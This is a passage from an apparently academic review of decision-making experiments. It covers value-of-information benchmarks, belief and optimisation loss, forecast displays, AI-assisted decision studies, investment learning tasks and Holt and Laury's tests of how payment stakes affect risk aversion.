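Without a forecast, the agent knows only that the average chance is 7.96%, so it never salts, and the baseline is −7.96. With a forecast that shows the standard deviation, it makes the better choice in each row, for an average loss of (0.62 + 4.78 + 8.94 + 8.41)/4, or 5.69. The benchmark is therefore −5.69, and the value of information is 2.27 points. A forecast that shows only the expected temperature has no value here, because that temperature never changes.

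The two expected penalties are equal when 100p = 10(1 − p), which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%. Wu and colleagues give a threshold of 0.1, which would be correct if salting carried a 10-point penalty whether or not it froze. The difference does not affect their results, because no forecast in the example gives a chance of freezing between 9.1% and 10%.

Researchers can use the value of information to check incentives before recruiting anyone. If participants receive $1 a trial plus or minus 1 cent for each point, the rational agent expects 92.0 cents without the forecast and 94.3 cents with it, so a participant who ignores the forecast gives up only 2.3 cents.

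In LeClerc's first experiment, the value of information was about $76 of game money on each low-error night that he analysed, since the benchmark cost $924 and always salting cost $1,000. On high-error nights it was zero. The students' average scores were below the baseline on both kinds of night, so the scores alone do not show that the forecasts were useful to them. But they salted on 74% of low-error nights above the threshold and 21% of those below it, so they were responding to the forecasts.

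### Separating beliefs from choices

To find out why participants fall short, Wu and colleagues calculate a calibrated score. For each answer that participants can give, the researcher works out how often the event happened when they gave it, then replaces the answer with the best action at that frequency. The total loss has two parts:

belief loss = (benchmark − calibrated score) / value of information

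optimisation loss = (calibrated score − actual score) / value of information

Belief loss and optimisation loss are meant to capture, respectively, a failure to tell different situations apart and a failure to turn the information into a good answer.

Suppose a participant in the imaginary salting experiment reads every forecast correctly but confuses the two buttons. She salts when the standard deviation is 2 or 3 and does not salt when it is 4 or 5, for an average cost of 11.47 points. Her answers separate the safer nights from the riskier ones, so a researcher can reach the benchmark by reversing them. Her belief loss is therefore zero, and her optimisation loss is 255% of the value of information.

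Now suppose she uses the right buttons and knows every chance exactly, but salts only when the chance is above 12%. Her only mistake is not salting when the chance is 10.56%, which raises her average cost to 6.09. Calibration cannot correct this mistake, because the chance of freezing averages 5.3% over the nights when she does not salt, and not salting is the best single response to those nights. The formula therefore counts the whole shortfall, about 18% of the value of information, as belief loss, although her beliefs are perfect.

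This happens because a yes-or-no choice shows only whether a person thinks the chance is above or below her threshold. She gives the same answer at 0.62% and at 10.56%, so the researcher cannot tell that she distinguishes the two chances.

Whenever participants beat the baseline on a binary choice, their measured optimisation loss must be zero. Calibration could replace their choices with always salting, never salting or the opposite of what they did. Participants who beat the baseline have already scored higher than the first two. The opposite strategy must score lower than both, because on each trial exactly one of the participants' choice and its opposite is to salt, so the two strategies' scores add up to the same total as the scores for always salting and never salting.

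Belief loss on a binary task can therefore reflect risk preferences and arithmetic mistakes as well as mistaken beliefs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that little can be learned about beliefs from such choices, and recommend offering more actions or asking people directly what they believe.

### What participants gained from the fantasy-sports charts

The fantasy-sports study by Kale and colleagues asked for both a hiring decision and an estimate of the player's effect. In their reanalysis, Wu and colleagues report a baseline of $1.57M of game money per decision and a benchmark of $1.77M. Over 32 decisions, someone who ignored the charts would expect $1.66 in total real pay, about 51 cents less than the $2.17 expected by someone who used them perfectly.

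The printed baseline appears to be slightly too low. An agent who never hires wins $3.17M half the time, averaging $1.585M. Wu and colleagues put the average chance of winning with a new player at 80.5%, so always hiring earns 3.17 × 0.805 − 1, or about $1.552M. An agent without a chart should never hire, so the baseline should be $1.585M. The printed figure is close to the average of the two fixed strategies. The correction lowers the reward for reading the charts well to about 47 cents, still more than a quarter of what a person could earn without them.

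Wu and colleagues used the statistical models from the original study to simulate 100 repetitions of the experiment. The hiring decisions scored above the baseline and fairly close to the benchmark with every type of chart.

They then scored the estimates as if participants had acted on them, hiring whenever the estimate was high enough to justify it. These scores were much closer to the baseline, but calibrating the estimates raised the scores considerably. Suppose a participant says 60% whenever the correct figure is 80%. If she acted on her estimate, she would not hire, but a researcher who knows her habit can treat 60% as a sign of a good player.

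Wu and colleagues conclude that participants had extracted much of the information from the charts but had trouble expressing it as a number. They argue that this casts doubt on explanations in which people perceive a probability one way and weight it another way when they decide. The calibrated scores show that the estimates contained useful information. But the researcher decodes that information, so participants could still have used one shortcut to estimate and another to decide.

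### When should you leave for the bus?

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, gave people many more options. Participants used a version of a phone app that predicts bus arrivals and chose when to reach the stop, from 0 to 30 minutes ahead. The analysis covers 408 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, most of whom made 40 decisions.

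Each person played one of three scenarios. In one, they earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 per minute waiting at the bus stop. Arriving too early wasted time, and arriving too late meant waiting for the next bus. The researchers based the payoffs on a survey of ten regular bus riders and converted the coins into a bonus on top of $1.25.

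Some participants saw only the bus's most likely arrival time. Others also saw the uncertainty in that estimate, shown as text, an interval, a probability curve, a dotplot, or a cumulative curve of the chance of still catching the bus. Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by dividing its expected payoff by the highest expected payoff available. By the last trial, people who saw dotplots with 50 dots averaged 97% of that maximum, 5 percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty.

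A score of 97% is less impressive when compared with the baseline Wu and colleagues calculated, which is what someone would earn by ignoring the display and choosing the best single waiting time on every trial. The last column shows how much of the value of information a person scoring 97% would gain in each scenario.

| Scenario | Coins per trial, best fixed choice | Coins per trial, optimum | Fixed choice as a share of optimum | Share of the value of information gained at 97% |
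|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch | 1,078.7 | 1,171.8 | 92.1% | 62% |
| Festival | 767.5 | 852.0 | 90.1% | 70% |
| Museum | 1,850.2 | 1,919.4 | 96.4% | 17% |

The percentages of the optimum are high partly because people earned many coins whatever they did. If the experimenters had subtracted 1,000 coins from every payoff in the brunch scenario, the best choices would have stayed the same, but the fixed choice would have earned only 46% of the optimum. The share of the value of information would not have changed.

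Over 40 trials, using the display would earn the rational agent only about 6 cents more in the brunch scenario, 28 cents more in the festival scenario and 4 cents more in the museum scenario. Wu and colleagues suggest subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's pay, so that a larger share of it depends on their decisions.

Wu and colleagues' reanalysis also changed the ranking of the displays. In average score over all trials, a text display ranked first in each of the three scenarios, and the 50-dot chart ranked fourth, fourth and eighth. The change may be partly due to method, because the original ranking used only the last trial and Wu and colleagues could not reproduce the original payoffs exactly.

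Calibration is more informative here than in a yes-or-no task, because a person's chosen times still show which buses she expects to be late even if she always reaches the stop three minutes too early. Wu and colleagues found that optimisation loss was large and belief loss was not the main problem. Participants distinguished between predictions reasonably well but did not choose the best times to leave.

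The comparison is demanding because the rational agent knows much more than the participants. Each prediction had a different average arrival time, so an agent who knew the full set of predictions could work out all the uncertainty in any one of them from its average alone, which a participant who had never seen the set could not do. For the agent, the display without uncertainty was therefore as informative as the dotplots.

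### What participants need to know

Hullman and colleagues would call a choice biased only if participants could have worked out the best one. When participants have to guess which problem the experimenter means, they may guess differently, and each may choose sensibly for the problem they think they face. The researcher then cannot tell whether someone chose badly or was solving a different problem well.

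In one hypothetical study, people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI system that predicts delays. Participants know that the system is right 80% of the time, but not how common delays are. Suppose the system correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. A flight predicted to be delayed then has an 80% chance of delay if half of all flights are delayed, but only a 31% chance if a tenth are.

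When both mistakes cost the same, a participant should reject the flight in the first case and book it in the second. Someone who follows the system's prediction may be right or wrong, depending on how common delays are, which the researcher has not told them. Participants in the imaginary study also see the system's confidence in each prediction, but the instructions do not explain exactly what the figure means. Hullman and colleagues recommend stating the probability that the prediction is correct, given the flight's details and what the system predicted. Participants would then not need to know how common delays are.

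An experiment can have complete instructions and still not be useful. In another imaginary study, participants see election forecasts, decide whether to vote, and receive a bonus if their candidate wins a simulated election that ignores their votes. If the researchers explained this and made voting costly, the best choice would clearly be never to vote. The experiment would then measure confusion about the rules rather than how well people use forecasts.

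In the salting experiments, students who saw only a temperature of 35°F had no direct way to know whether the chance of freezing was 15% or 20%, so by the same argument, their not salting at 20% is weak evidence of bias. Students who saw the percentage and knew the cost and penalty could work out which choice maximised expected game money. Their failure to salt just above the threshold is better evidence of bias, although the payment rule complicates it.

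The table breaks down the 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that Hullman and colleagues reviewed, which appeared at computing conferences between 2018 and 2021.

| Did participants have enough information to find the best choice? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| Unclear from the published paper | 4 |

Only 7 of the 39 studies clearly used the same rule to pay participants and to evaluate their answers. Two researchers divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult cases, so many classifications depend on one person's reading. The review does not cover how often lottery experiments have the same problem.

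A later review suggests that payment in this field often gives little guidance about what counts as a good decision. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) examined 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI assistance. About half mentioned a bonus, and around 40 mentioned only a fixed payment, although the published counts do not quite add up. Researchers usually did not explain how they chose the amount. A fixed payment can still motivate people to try, but they cannot learn from it whether a missed delay is worse than a false alarm.

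Hullman and colleagues also respond to critics of expected utility theory. They argue that researchers need a defined standard before they can measure departures from it, and do not claim that people behave like rational agents. They think a researcher who rejects expected utility should justify another standard with equal rigour, for example by deriving it from clear assumptions, and that few alternatives have foundations as strong.

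Another objection is that imposing one set of values on participants hides real differences in what they care about. Hullman and colleagues reply that vague instructions do not reliably reveal what people value, because answers also vary with how people interpret the task. Researchers who want to learn about people's values can study them directly, without judging decisions as good or bad.

This is a better defense of expected utility than of risk neutrality. By Rabin's argument, the two nearly coincide when only a few dollars are at stake, but the stakes that matter are the dollars participants take home. A student in LeClerc's experiments who fully understood the bonus could have had good reason not to salt the roads.

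## Repeated investment tasks with learning from feedback

People who repeatedly make the same kind of investment see how their earlier decisions turned out. Whether they should react to those results depends on the task. Past tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one, but a stock's past dividends can help an investor judge whether to hold it.

### The same coin flip 20 times

In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave each participant $20 of play money, to be exchanged later for a gift certificate of the same value. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could keep $1 or hand it to the experimenter, who tossed a coin. The participant lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails.

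The expected value of investing is 0.5 × $2.50, or $1.25, compared with $1 for keeping the money. A risk-neutral person invests every time, and would do so at any chance of winning above 40%. Always investing earns $25 on average. It has a 13% chance of leaving a participant with less than $20, which happens if seven or fewer of the 20 tosses come up tails. Like Samuelson's colleague, someone who gives losses twice as much weight as gains would refuse a single round but accept the whole series.

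Shiv and colleagues suspected that emotion causes people to refuse such bets. They tested 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion, 7 patients with damage elsewhere and 19 people without brain damage.

| | Damage to emotion-related areas | Other brain damage | No brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested, all rounds | 83.7% | 60.7% | 57.6% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 37.1% | 40.5% |
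| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Average earnings | $25.70 | $20.07 | $22.80 |
| Expected earnings at that rate of investing | $24.19 | $23.04 | $22.88 |

The last row gives expected earnings, which are the original $20 plus 25 cents for each investment. Comparing these with actual earnings shows how much luck affected the results. Patients with damage to emotion-related areas earned $2.90 more than people without brain damage, but their expected earnings were only $1.31 higher. The patients with other damage invested slightly more often than people without brain damage but earned less.

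The reaction to losses is more informative, because neither a fixed attitude to risk nor a constant mistake about the odds can explain why people without brain damage invested so much less often after losing than after winning. The experimenter tossed the coin in plain view, so a loss gave participants no reason to change their estimate of the odds, and it hardly changed their wealth.

Shiv and colleagues attribute the pattern to emotional reactions, but they did not measure emotion. In a follow-up, *The dark side of emotion in decision-making* (2005), Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara considered whether people had subtracted the $1 cost twice, which would make investing seem worth only 75 cents. Someone who made that mistake throughout would invest at a constant rate, but the median rate among people without brain damage fell from 80% in the first five rounds to 40% in the last five.

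The samples were small, and the 15 patients had three kinds of brain damage, in groups of eight, four and three. The follow-up added 32 people in treatment for drug or alcohol dependence, who invested in 81% of rounds. The follow-up was probably not an independent replication, because the results for the 19 people without brain damage are identical in both papers. The people with dependence were about 15 years younger on average than that comparison group.

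Another weakness of the design is that investing was always the better choice, so anyone who invested every time without thinking would match the benchmark perfectly. Shiv and colleagues do not regard the participants with dependence as better decision-makers in general. They expected these participants to keep investing, and lose heavily, even if the bets had a negative expected value. An experiment that mixed bets with positive and negative expected values could test whether the patients judged investments better or were simply less deterred by risk.

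### Knowing which round is last

People may also change their behaviour when they know a series is about to end. In *Longshot or Favorite*, Wang, Zhang and Xing (2021) gave 104 students in Beijing ten tokens each to bet with over 20 rounds. In each round, a student could decline to bet, bet on a coin for a 1 in 2 chance of double the stake, or bet on a die for a 1 in 6 chance of six times the stake. If those payouts include the original stake, both bets are fair and a risk-neutral person would be indifferent between the three options.

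About half of the students knew in advance that there would be 20 rounds. These students chose the die 47% of the time in the last round, up from an average of 19% in the earlier rounds. They mostly switched from the coin, and declined to bet about as often as before. Students who did not know when the task would end did not bet on the die more often in the last round, and more of them declined to bet.

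Wang and colleagues suggest that people want an emotionally rewarding ending. Students who knew the end was coming and reported a stronger emotional motive in the last round bet more on the die, but they reported their motives only after seeing the results.

The payment rule is another possible explanation. Each token was worth 1 yuan, and students received at least 5 yuan even if they had fewer than five tokens left. A student with five tokens before the last round would receive 5 yuan by not betting, an expected 7.5 yuan by betting all five on the coin, or an expected 9.2 yuan or so by betting all five on the die. Students with few tokens therefore had a financial reason to choose the die if they knew about the minimum and knew that the round was the last. The minimum payment cannot explain every case. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Craig McKenzie and others in which people took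 more risk in the last round whether they had been winning or losing.

Shiv and colleagues told participants only that there would be several rounds, so an ending effect is unlikely to have influenced their results much.

### Working out which stock is better

In *The Neural Basis of Financial Risk-Taking*, Kuhnen and Knutson (2005) asked 19 people to learn from payoffs while in a brain scanner, whereas participants in the coin-flip task already knew the odds. On each trial, each person chose between two stocks and a bond that always paid $1. One stock was good and the other was bad, and the researchers assigned these roles at random at the start of each block of ten trials.

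| | Pays $10 | Pays $0 | Loses $10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good stock | 50% | 25% | 25% | $2.50 |
| Bad stock | 25% | 25% | 50% | −$2.50 |

Participants knew these probabilities but not which stock was which. After every choice, they saw the payoffs of both stocks, so they could learn as much by choosing the bond as by choosing a stock. The benchmark therefore need not include a reward for experimenting.

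If a stock has probability x of being the good one, its expected payoff is

2.50x − 2.50(1 − x) = 2.50(2x − 1).

This is at least $1 when x is 70% or more. Below that, a risk-neutral person chooses the bond.

Suppose that, on the first trial, stock T pays $10 and stock R loses $10. The probability of this result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if T is the good stock, and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 if R is. Each stock started with a 50% chance of being good, so Bayes' rule gives

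P(T is good) = (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.0625) = 0.8.

T's expected payoff on the next trial is $1.50, so a risk-neutral person chooses it. If R had paid nothing instead of losing $10, the probability that T is good would be only 67%, and T's expected payoff would be 83 cents. The bond would then be the better choice, even though T had just paid $10.

Each gain on T or loss on R doubles the odds that T is good, and each loss on T or gain on R halves them. The probability that the better-looking stock is good can therefore only be 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and so on. A moderately risk-averse person with a threshold of 75% would make the same choices as the benchmark.

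Kuhnen and Knutson defined a "risk-seeking mistake" as choosing a stock when the bond was better, and a "risk-aversion mistake" as choosing the bond when a stock was better. Participants kept a tenth of their earnings, so they could win or lose at most $1 on a trial. Kuhnen and Knutson cited Rabin's theorem to justify assuming risk neutrality at such small stakes.

Participants with graduate training in finance and statistics made risk-seeking mistakes on 26% of the trials where such mistakes were possible, and risk-aversion mistakes on 23%. The figures for other participants were 35% and 29%, but the differences were not statistically significant in such a small sample.

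Some mistakes cost more than others. Choosing a stock with a 67% chance of being good reduced a participant's expected pay by less than 2 cents, while choosing the bond over a stock with an 80% chance reduced it by 5 cents. Choosing a stock at the start of a block, before there was any evidence, cost 10 cents.

Loss aversion of the size often reported for single bets does not fit these choices well. Someone who gave losses double weight and judged each trial separately would never choose a stock, even one they knew was good, because its value would be 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 0. But participants chose stocks on just over half of the trials.

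### Brain activity before a choice

Kuhnen and Knutson focused on two brain regions. Earlier studies had linked the nucleus accumbens to anticipating gains, and the anterior insula to anticipating pain and other unpleasant events.

After trials in which participants chose the bond, greater nucleus accumbens activity preceded switches to a stock, including risk-seeking mistakes. After trials in which they chose a stock, greater anterior insula activity preceded switches to the bond, including risk-aversion mistakes. These relationships remained after Kuhnen and Knutson controlled for uncertainty about the stocks and for earlier earnings.

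The brain measurements did little to improve predictions of individual choices, raising the models' R-squared, a measure of fit, by only about 1%. The timing also leaves it unclear whether the activity influenced a decision or followed it. Kuhnen and Knutson favour the first interpretation, because activity that merely reflected a decision to buy a stock should have predicted that choice regardless of which asset the participant had held before.

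The experiment did not measure participants' beliefs, so some "risk-aversion mistakes" may have come from misjudging the evidence rather than from attitudes to risk.

### Separating pessimism from dislike of risk

In *Asymmetric Learning from Financial Information*, Kuhnen (2015) used a later version of the task in which participants chose between one stock and a bond, saw the stock's dividend, and then estimated the probability that the stock was good. They made 60 choices in blocks of six, and Kuhnen paid them for both their investments and accurate estimates. In a separate task, they saw dividends and gave estimates without investing.

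In gain blocks, the stock paid $10 or $2 and the bond paid $6. In loss blocks, the stock lost $2 or $10 and the bond lost $6. A good stock had a 70% chance of the better result on each trial, and a bad stock had a 30% chance. In a gain block, a good stock is therefore worth $7.60 on average and a bad one $4.40. In both gain and loss blocks, a risk-neutral person chooses the stock if its chance of being good is above 50%.

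Suppose Ruth sees dividends of $10, $2 and $10. The correct probability that the stock is good is 70%, which makes its expected payoff $6.64, but she chooses the bond. If she says the probability is 40%, she expects the stock to pay only $5.68, so the bond is the best choice for a risk-neutral person with that belief. Her mistake was to be too pessimistic. If she says 70% and still chooses the bond, pessimism cannot be the reason. She may dislike risk or have chosen carelessly. Researchers can check for carelessness by seeing whether she makes the same choice repeatedly.

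Kuhnen found that estimates were 3 to 5 percentage points lower in loss blocks than in gain blocks with equivalent evidence. Participants lowered their estimates more after losing $10 than after gaining only $2, although each was the worse result in its block and should have had the same effect. They reacted about equally to the better results, a loss of $2 and a gain of $10. Paying more attention to larger numbers would not explain this pattern, because it should also have made participants react more to gaining $10 than to losing $2.

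CFA Institute's summary of the study, *Asymmetric Learning from Financial Information* (2016), reports samples of 87 people in the United States and 203 in a Romanian replication. It also reports that differences in risk tolerance did not account for the results. *Risk-Taking and Asymmetric Learning in Boom and Bust Markets* reports a similar pattern, with investors in falling markets giving more weight to unfavourable results.

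A bias of this size would not often change which choice seems best. After one more good dividend than bad, the correct probability is 70%, and a person who underestimated it by 5 percentage points would still buy the stock. The bias would matter mainly when good and bad dividends were equal in number, but the two assets are then equally valuable. Larger errors in judging the evidence could do more harm.

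In *The Effect of Prior Choices on Expectations and Subsequent Portfolio Decisions*, Kuhnen, Rudorf and Weber (2017) compared stated beliefs with later choices. Their participants, 46 men in Bonn, each made 96 choices in a similar task.

| Stated probability that the stock is good | Chose the stock on the next trial |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 22% |
| Between 30% and 50% | 29% |
| 50% | 47% |
| Between 50% and 70% | 72% |
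| Above 70% | 75% |

The indifference point was close to 50%, as it should be for a risk-neutral person, so these participants showed little general dislike of risk given their own beliefs. But the table combines gain and loss blocks, and caution in one could offset risk-seeking in the other. Choices were also inconsistent. Participants who thought the stock was very likely to be good still chose the bond a quarter of the time.

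Participants earned much less than they could have by learning from the dividends. In simulations by Kuhnen and colleagues, always choosing the bond earned €25, following the most recent dividend earned €58, and using Bayes' rule earned about €65. Participants received €41.40 on average, including payments for accurate estimates. The researchers guaranteed €20 an hour, or about €40 for the session, so many participants must have finished at or near the minimum. Anyone who knew about the guarantee and expected to fall below it had little financial reason to choose carefully.

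### Dopamine and persistence

In *Multivariate associations between dopamine receptor availability and risky investment decision-making across adulthood*, Green, Crawford and colleagues (2023) gave Kuhnen's task to 35 healthy adults aged 26 to 79. In a separate brain scan, they measured the availability of certain receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and reward.

Participants' estimates differed from the correct probability by an average of 26 percentage points, almost as much as if they had ignored the dividends and always answered 50% (about 27 points). But they chose the worse asset on only 23% of trials, compared with at least 36% for someone choosing at random. Like the people who read charts in the fantasy-sports game, they used the evidence better in their choices than in their estimates.

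They also chose the stock on 71% of first trials, when they had no evidence and both assets had the same expected value. They would see the stock's dividend either way, so they could not learn more by choosing it. This suggests some liking for risk, in contrast to the nearly even split in Bonn.

Green and colleagues measured "choice inflexibility", the tendency to stay with the first asset chosen in a block after the evidence had turned against it. Older people and people with fewer available receptors in the amygdala were more inflexible. Each factor explained 12% to 15% of the variation.

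The main analysis combined age and receptor availability in four brain regions into one score, and five measures of behaviour into another. The two scores correlated at 0.76. However, the method weights the variables to maximise this correlation, so with ten variables and only 35 people it is probably too high. Green and colleagues call the results preliminary and cite one guideline that would require 200 participants. The study also cannot show whether receptor availability causes inflexibility.

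### Responsibility for an earlier choice

Kuhnen and colleagues had already found this kind of persistence in Bonn, and their data on beliefs suggest a reason for it. People learned more from news that supported the choice they had just made. After a good dividend, stockholders' estimates were about 9 percentage points higher than bondholders', even when their previous estimates had been the same. After a bad dividend, bondholders' estimates were about 4 points lower than stockholders'.

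This affected later investments. Participants who chose the stock on the first trial of a block were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose it on each of the next five trials, after allowing for the dividends they had seen. The researchers compared blocks within each person, so a stable attitude to risk cannot explain the difference.

Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, tested the effect of responsibility more directly with a card game based on poker. In the first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds against a computer for a bonus of up to €7.80. They could pay 10, 20, 40, 80 and then 160 points to reveal up to five shared cards, or quit and keep their unspent points. Players who stayed to the end received twice their total investment if they won and nothing if they lost.

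Suppose a player has spent 150 points and must decide whether to spend the remaining 160 on the last card. Quitting keeps the 160, and buying the card brings 620 if the player wins. Ignoring ties, a risk-neutral player buys the card if the chance of winning is above 160/620, or about 26%. This threshold is the same whoever decided to spend the first 150 points.

Participants made every decision in half of the rounds, while in the other half the computer had already paid for one to four cards. At the same calculated odds, participants were more likely to continue after making the previous investment themselves than after the computer had made it. The size of this difference depended on the odds and the number of earlier investments.

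Part of this difference might come from the hands that people chose to play. In their own rounds, participants reached the later stages only with hands they had liked, while the computer could commit them to hands they would have abandoned. Participants had to judge the odds from the cards, so they might have been more optimistic about the hands they had chosen, even when the calculated odds were equal.

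Doerflinger and colleagues addressed this in two further experiments by recording whether participants had preferred the initial investment. Both preference and responsibility made participants more likely to continue. Participants continued more often after their own decisions than after the best possible decisions by an algorithm, and responsibility made their decisions worse overall. In the third experiment, describing the results as losses instead of gains also increased reinvestment.

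People who feel responsible may continue with a bad hand too long, while people who do not may abandon a good one too early. The first experiment recorded only decisions, so it cannot show whether responsibility made participants more optimistic about winning, as in Bonn, or more willing to continue at odds they judged correctly.

### The benchmark depends on the prior

In learning tasks, researchers can check each step from evidence to choice by comparing a person's probability estimate with the correct probability, then comparing the choice with the estimate. They can also test whether something that should not matter, such as who made the last investment, affects the estimate or the choice. But the correct probability depends on the prior, the probability that the stock is good before anyone has seen a dividend.

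In the single-stock task, each good dividend multiplies the odds that the stock is good by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The table gives the resulting probabilities for four priors.

| Prior | After one good dividend | After two good dividends | Good dividends in a row needed before the stock is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 1 |
| 30% | 50% | 70% | 2 |
| 20% | 37% | 58% | 2 |
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 3 |

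Choosing the bond after one good dividend is a mistake if half of all stocks are good, but the right choice if only a fifth are. Someone who started out believing that a fifth were good and updated perfectly would still look pessimistic and risk-averse to a researcher who assumed 50%.

Kuhnen and colleagues therefore told participants in Bonn that the chance of a good stock was 50% in every block, and started the task only after participants confirmed that they understood. In Kuhnen and Knutson's version, one of the two stocks was always good, so a participant with no reason to favour either would start at 50% anyway. Participants must also accept that each block is independent. A person who has just seen three bad stocks in a row may think that a good one is due and begin the next block with a prior above 50%.

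Investors outside the laboratory are not told the prior. Someone who stays out of the stock market after two good years may be too pessimistic about the evidence, may dislike risk, or may have started with a low opinion of stocks and revised it correctly. A researcher who sees only their choices cannot tell which explanation is right.

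## Experiments on payment: real money, stake size and lottery tickets

Experimental economists usually pay participants according to their choices, because they assume that people reveal their true preferences only when money is at stake. Psychologists more often ask about imaginary money, as Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2022) note in *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*. If payment changes what people choose, their measured departure from the risk-neutral benchmark depends partly on how much the experimenter pays and how the payment is determined.

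### Ten choices at rising stakes

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, used a list of ten choices that has since become a standard test of risk attitudes. Each choice is between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In each choice, both lotteries offer the same chance of their higher payoff, and that chance rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

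| Row | Chance of the higher payoff | Expected value, safer lottery | Expected value, riskier lottery | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | safer |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | safer |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | riskier |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | riskier |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | riskier |

The two lotteries have equal expected values when the chance of the higher prize is 44.8%, so a risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one. Even a very cautious person should switch by the last row, which offers a certain $3.85 instead of a certain $2.00. Holt and Laury measured risk aversion by counting safe choices.

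Their 212 participants were mostly students, with some business school faculty. Everyone began with the list above, and the experimenters paid for one row drawn at random. Most people then completed the list with imaginary payoffs 20, 50 or 90 times as large, completed it again with real payoffs of that size, and finally returned to the original stakes. Some participants in the 20-times sessions saw only the imaginary or only the real larger payoffs.

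| Stakes | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery | Average safe choices, imaginary money | Average safe choices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $2.00 or $1.60 | $3.85 or $0.10 | not tested | 5.2 (212 people) |
| 20 times | $40 or $32 | $77 or $2 | 4.9 (118) | 6.0 (150) |
| 50 times | $100 or $80 | $192.50 or $5 | 5.1 (19) | 6.8 (19) |
| 90 times | $180 or $144 | $346.50 or $9 | 5.3 (18) | 7.2 (18) |

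At the original stakes, about two-thirds of participants made more than four safe choices. Raising imaginary payoffs made no significant difference, but raising real ones made people much more cautious. Of the 93 people who completed both the real and imaginary versions at 20 times the original stakes, 44 made more safe choices for real money, 7 made fewer and 42 made the same number. At 90 times the stakes, 6 of the 18 participants chose the riskier lottery only in the last row, where it had no chance of paying just $9.

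This caution was expensive. At 90 times the stakes, someone who makes seven safe choices accepts an expected $169 in the seventh row, where the risky option has an expected value of $245.

Guessing cannot explain the increase. A risk-neutral person who guessed in every row would make five safe choices on average, fewer than participants made at any of the higher real stakes. Most people also chose consistently. In the first round, only 28 of the 212 ever went back to the safer lottery after choosing the riskier one.

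Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had defended using hypothetical choices in experiments on the assumption that people often know how they would behave in real ones. Holt and Laury conclude, however, that people underestimate how much they will avoid risk when a lot of money is at stake.

The increase is also a problem for several models of choice. Someone with logarithmic utility and $50,000 would make four safe choices at all of these stakes. If people value each payoff by a power function, multiplying all the payoffs by the same number should not change their choices. The scale invariance that Khaw and colleagues found among Columbia students would also imply no change.

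Constant absolute risk aversion, in which A is the same at every level of wealth, has the opposite problem. A coefficient that correctly predicts about five safe choices at the original stakes predicts nine at 20 times those stakes, but participants averaged six. Holt and Laury therefore combined this function with the power function:

u(x) = [1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r))] / a

With a = 0.029, r = 0.269 and an allowance for random errors, the function fits average choices closely from a few dollars to several hundred. But x is only the lottery payoff and excludes the person's savings. The function is therefore an example of the utility of income that Cox and Sadiraj defend, and it does not resolve Rabin's objection to utility of wealth.

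### Separating stakes from task order

Participants had always completed the list at least once before facing the high real stakes, so experience with the task could have made them more cautious. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) raised this objection in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, and tested it with 178 people at the University of South Carolina. Of these, 123 completed the list at the original stakes and then at ten times those stakes. The other 55 completed it only at the higher stakes.

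The table expresses their results as the exponent α of a power function, where 1 means risk neutrality and lower values mean greater risk aversion.

| Stakes | Earlier experience with the list | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.63 |
| 10 times | none | 0.43 |
| 10 times | original stakes | 0.26 |

Higher stakes alone lowered α by 0.20, just over half of the 0.37 drop among people who did both versions. Harrison and colleagues therefore agree that real stakes increase risk aversion, but think Holt and Laury overestimated the effect.

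Holt and Laury (2005) gave each of 168 students at the University of Virginia only one version of the list, so task order could not affect the results. At the original stakes, students averaged 5.7 safe choices for real money and 5.6 for imaginary money. At 20 times the stakes, they averaged 6.7 for real money and 5.7 for imaginary money. The results suggest that choices about imaginary money are a reasonable substitute for choices about real money when only a few dollars are at stake, but not when the stakes are much higher.

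### Paid and unpaid versions of four tasks

Hackethal and colleagues compared paid and unpaid choices in a much larger online experiment in 2020. Their 1,480 participants were 821 private investors with accounts at a German bank, 244 investment professionals, and 415 students at the University of Innsbruck. Investors and professionals received a fixed fee of €12, and students received €3. The researchers randomly assigned about half of each group to receive additional money that depended on one of their choices.

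Participants completed Holt and Laury's list and three other tasks. In one, they chose repeatedly between a coin flip for €45 and various sure amounts. In another, they picked one of six coin flips, ranging from a certain €21 to an even chance of €52 or €2. In the last, an investment game, they decided how much of €24 to risk. For students, these amounts were a quarter as large.

Payment made no significant difference in 10 of the 12 comparisons, one for each combination of task and group. Both exceptions involved Holt and Laury's list, on which paid students and paid professionals were more cautious than unpaid ones, by an average of less than half a row in each group. Payment also did not significantly change how often people gave inconsistent answers, and it generally had no effect on how long they took to choose.

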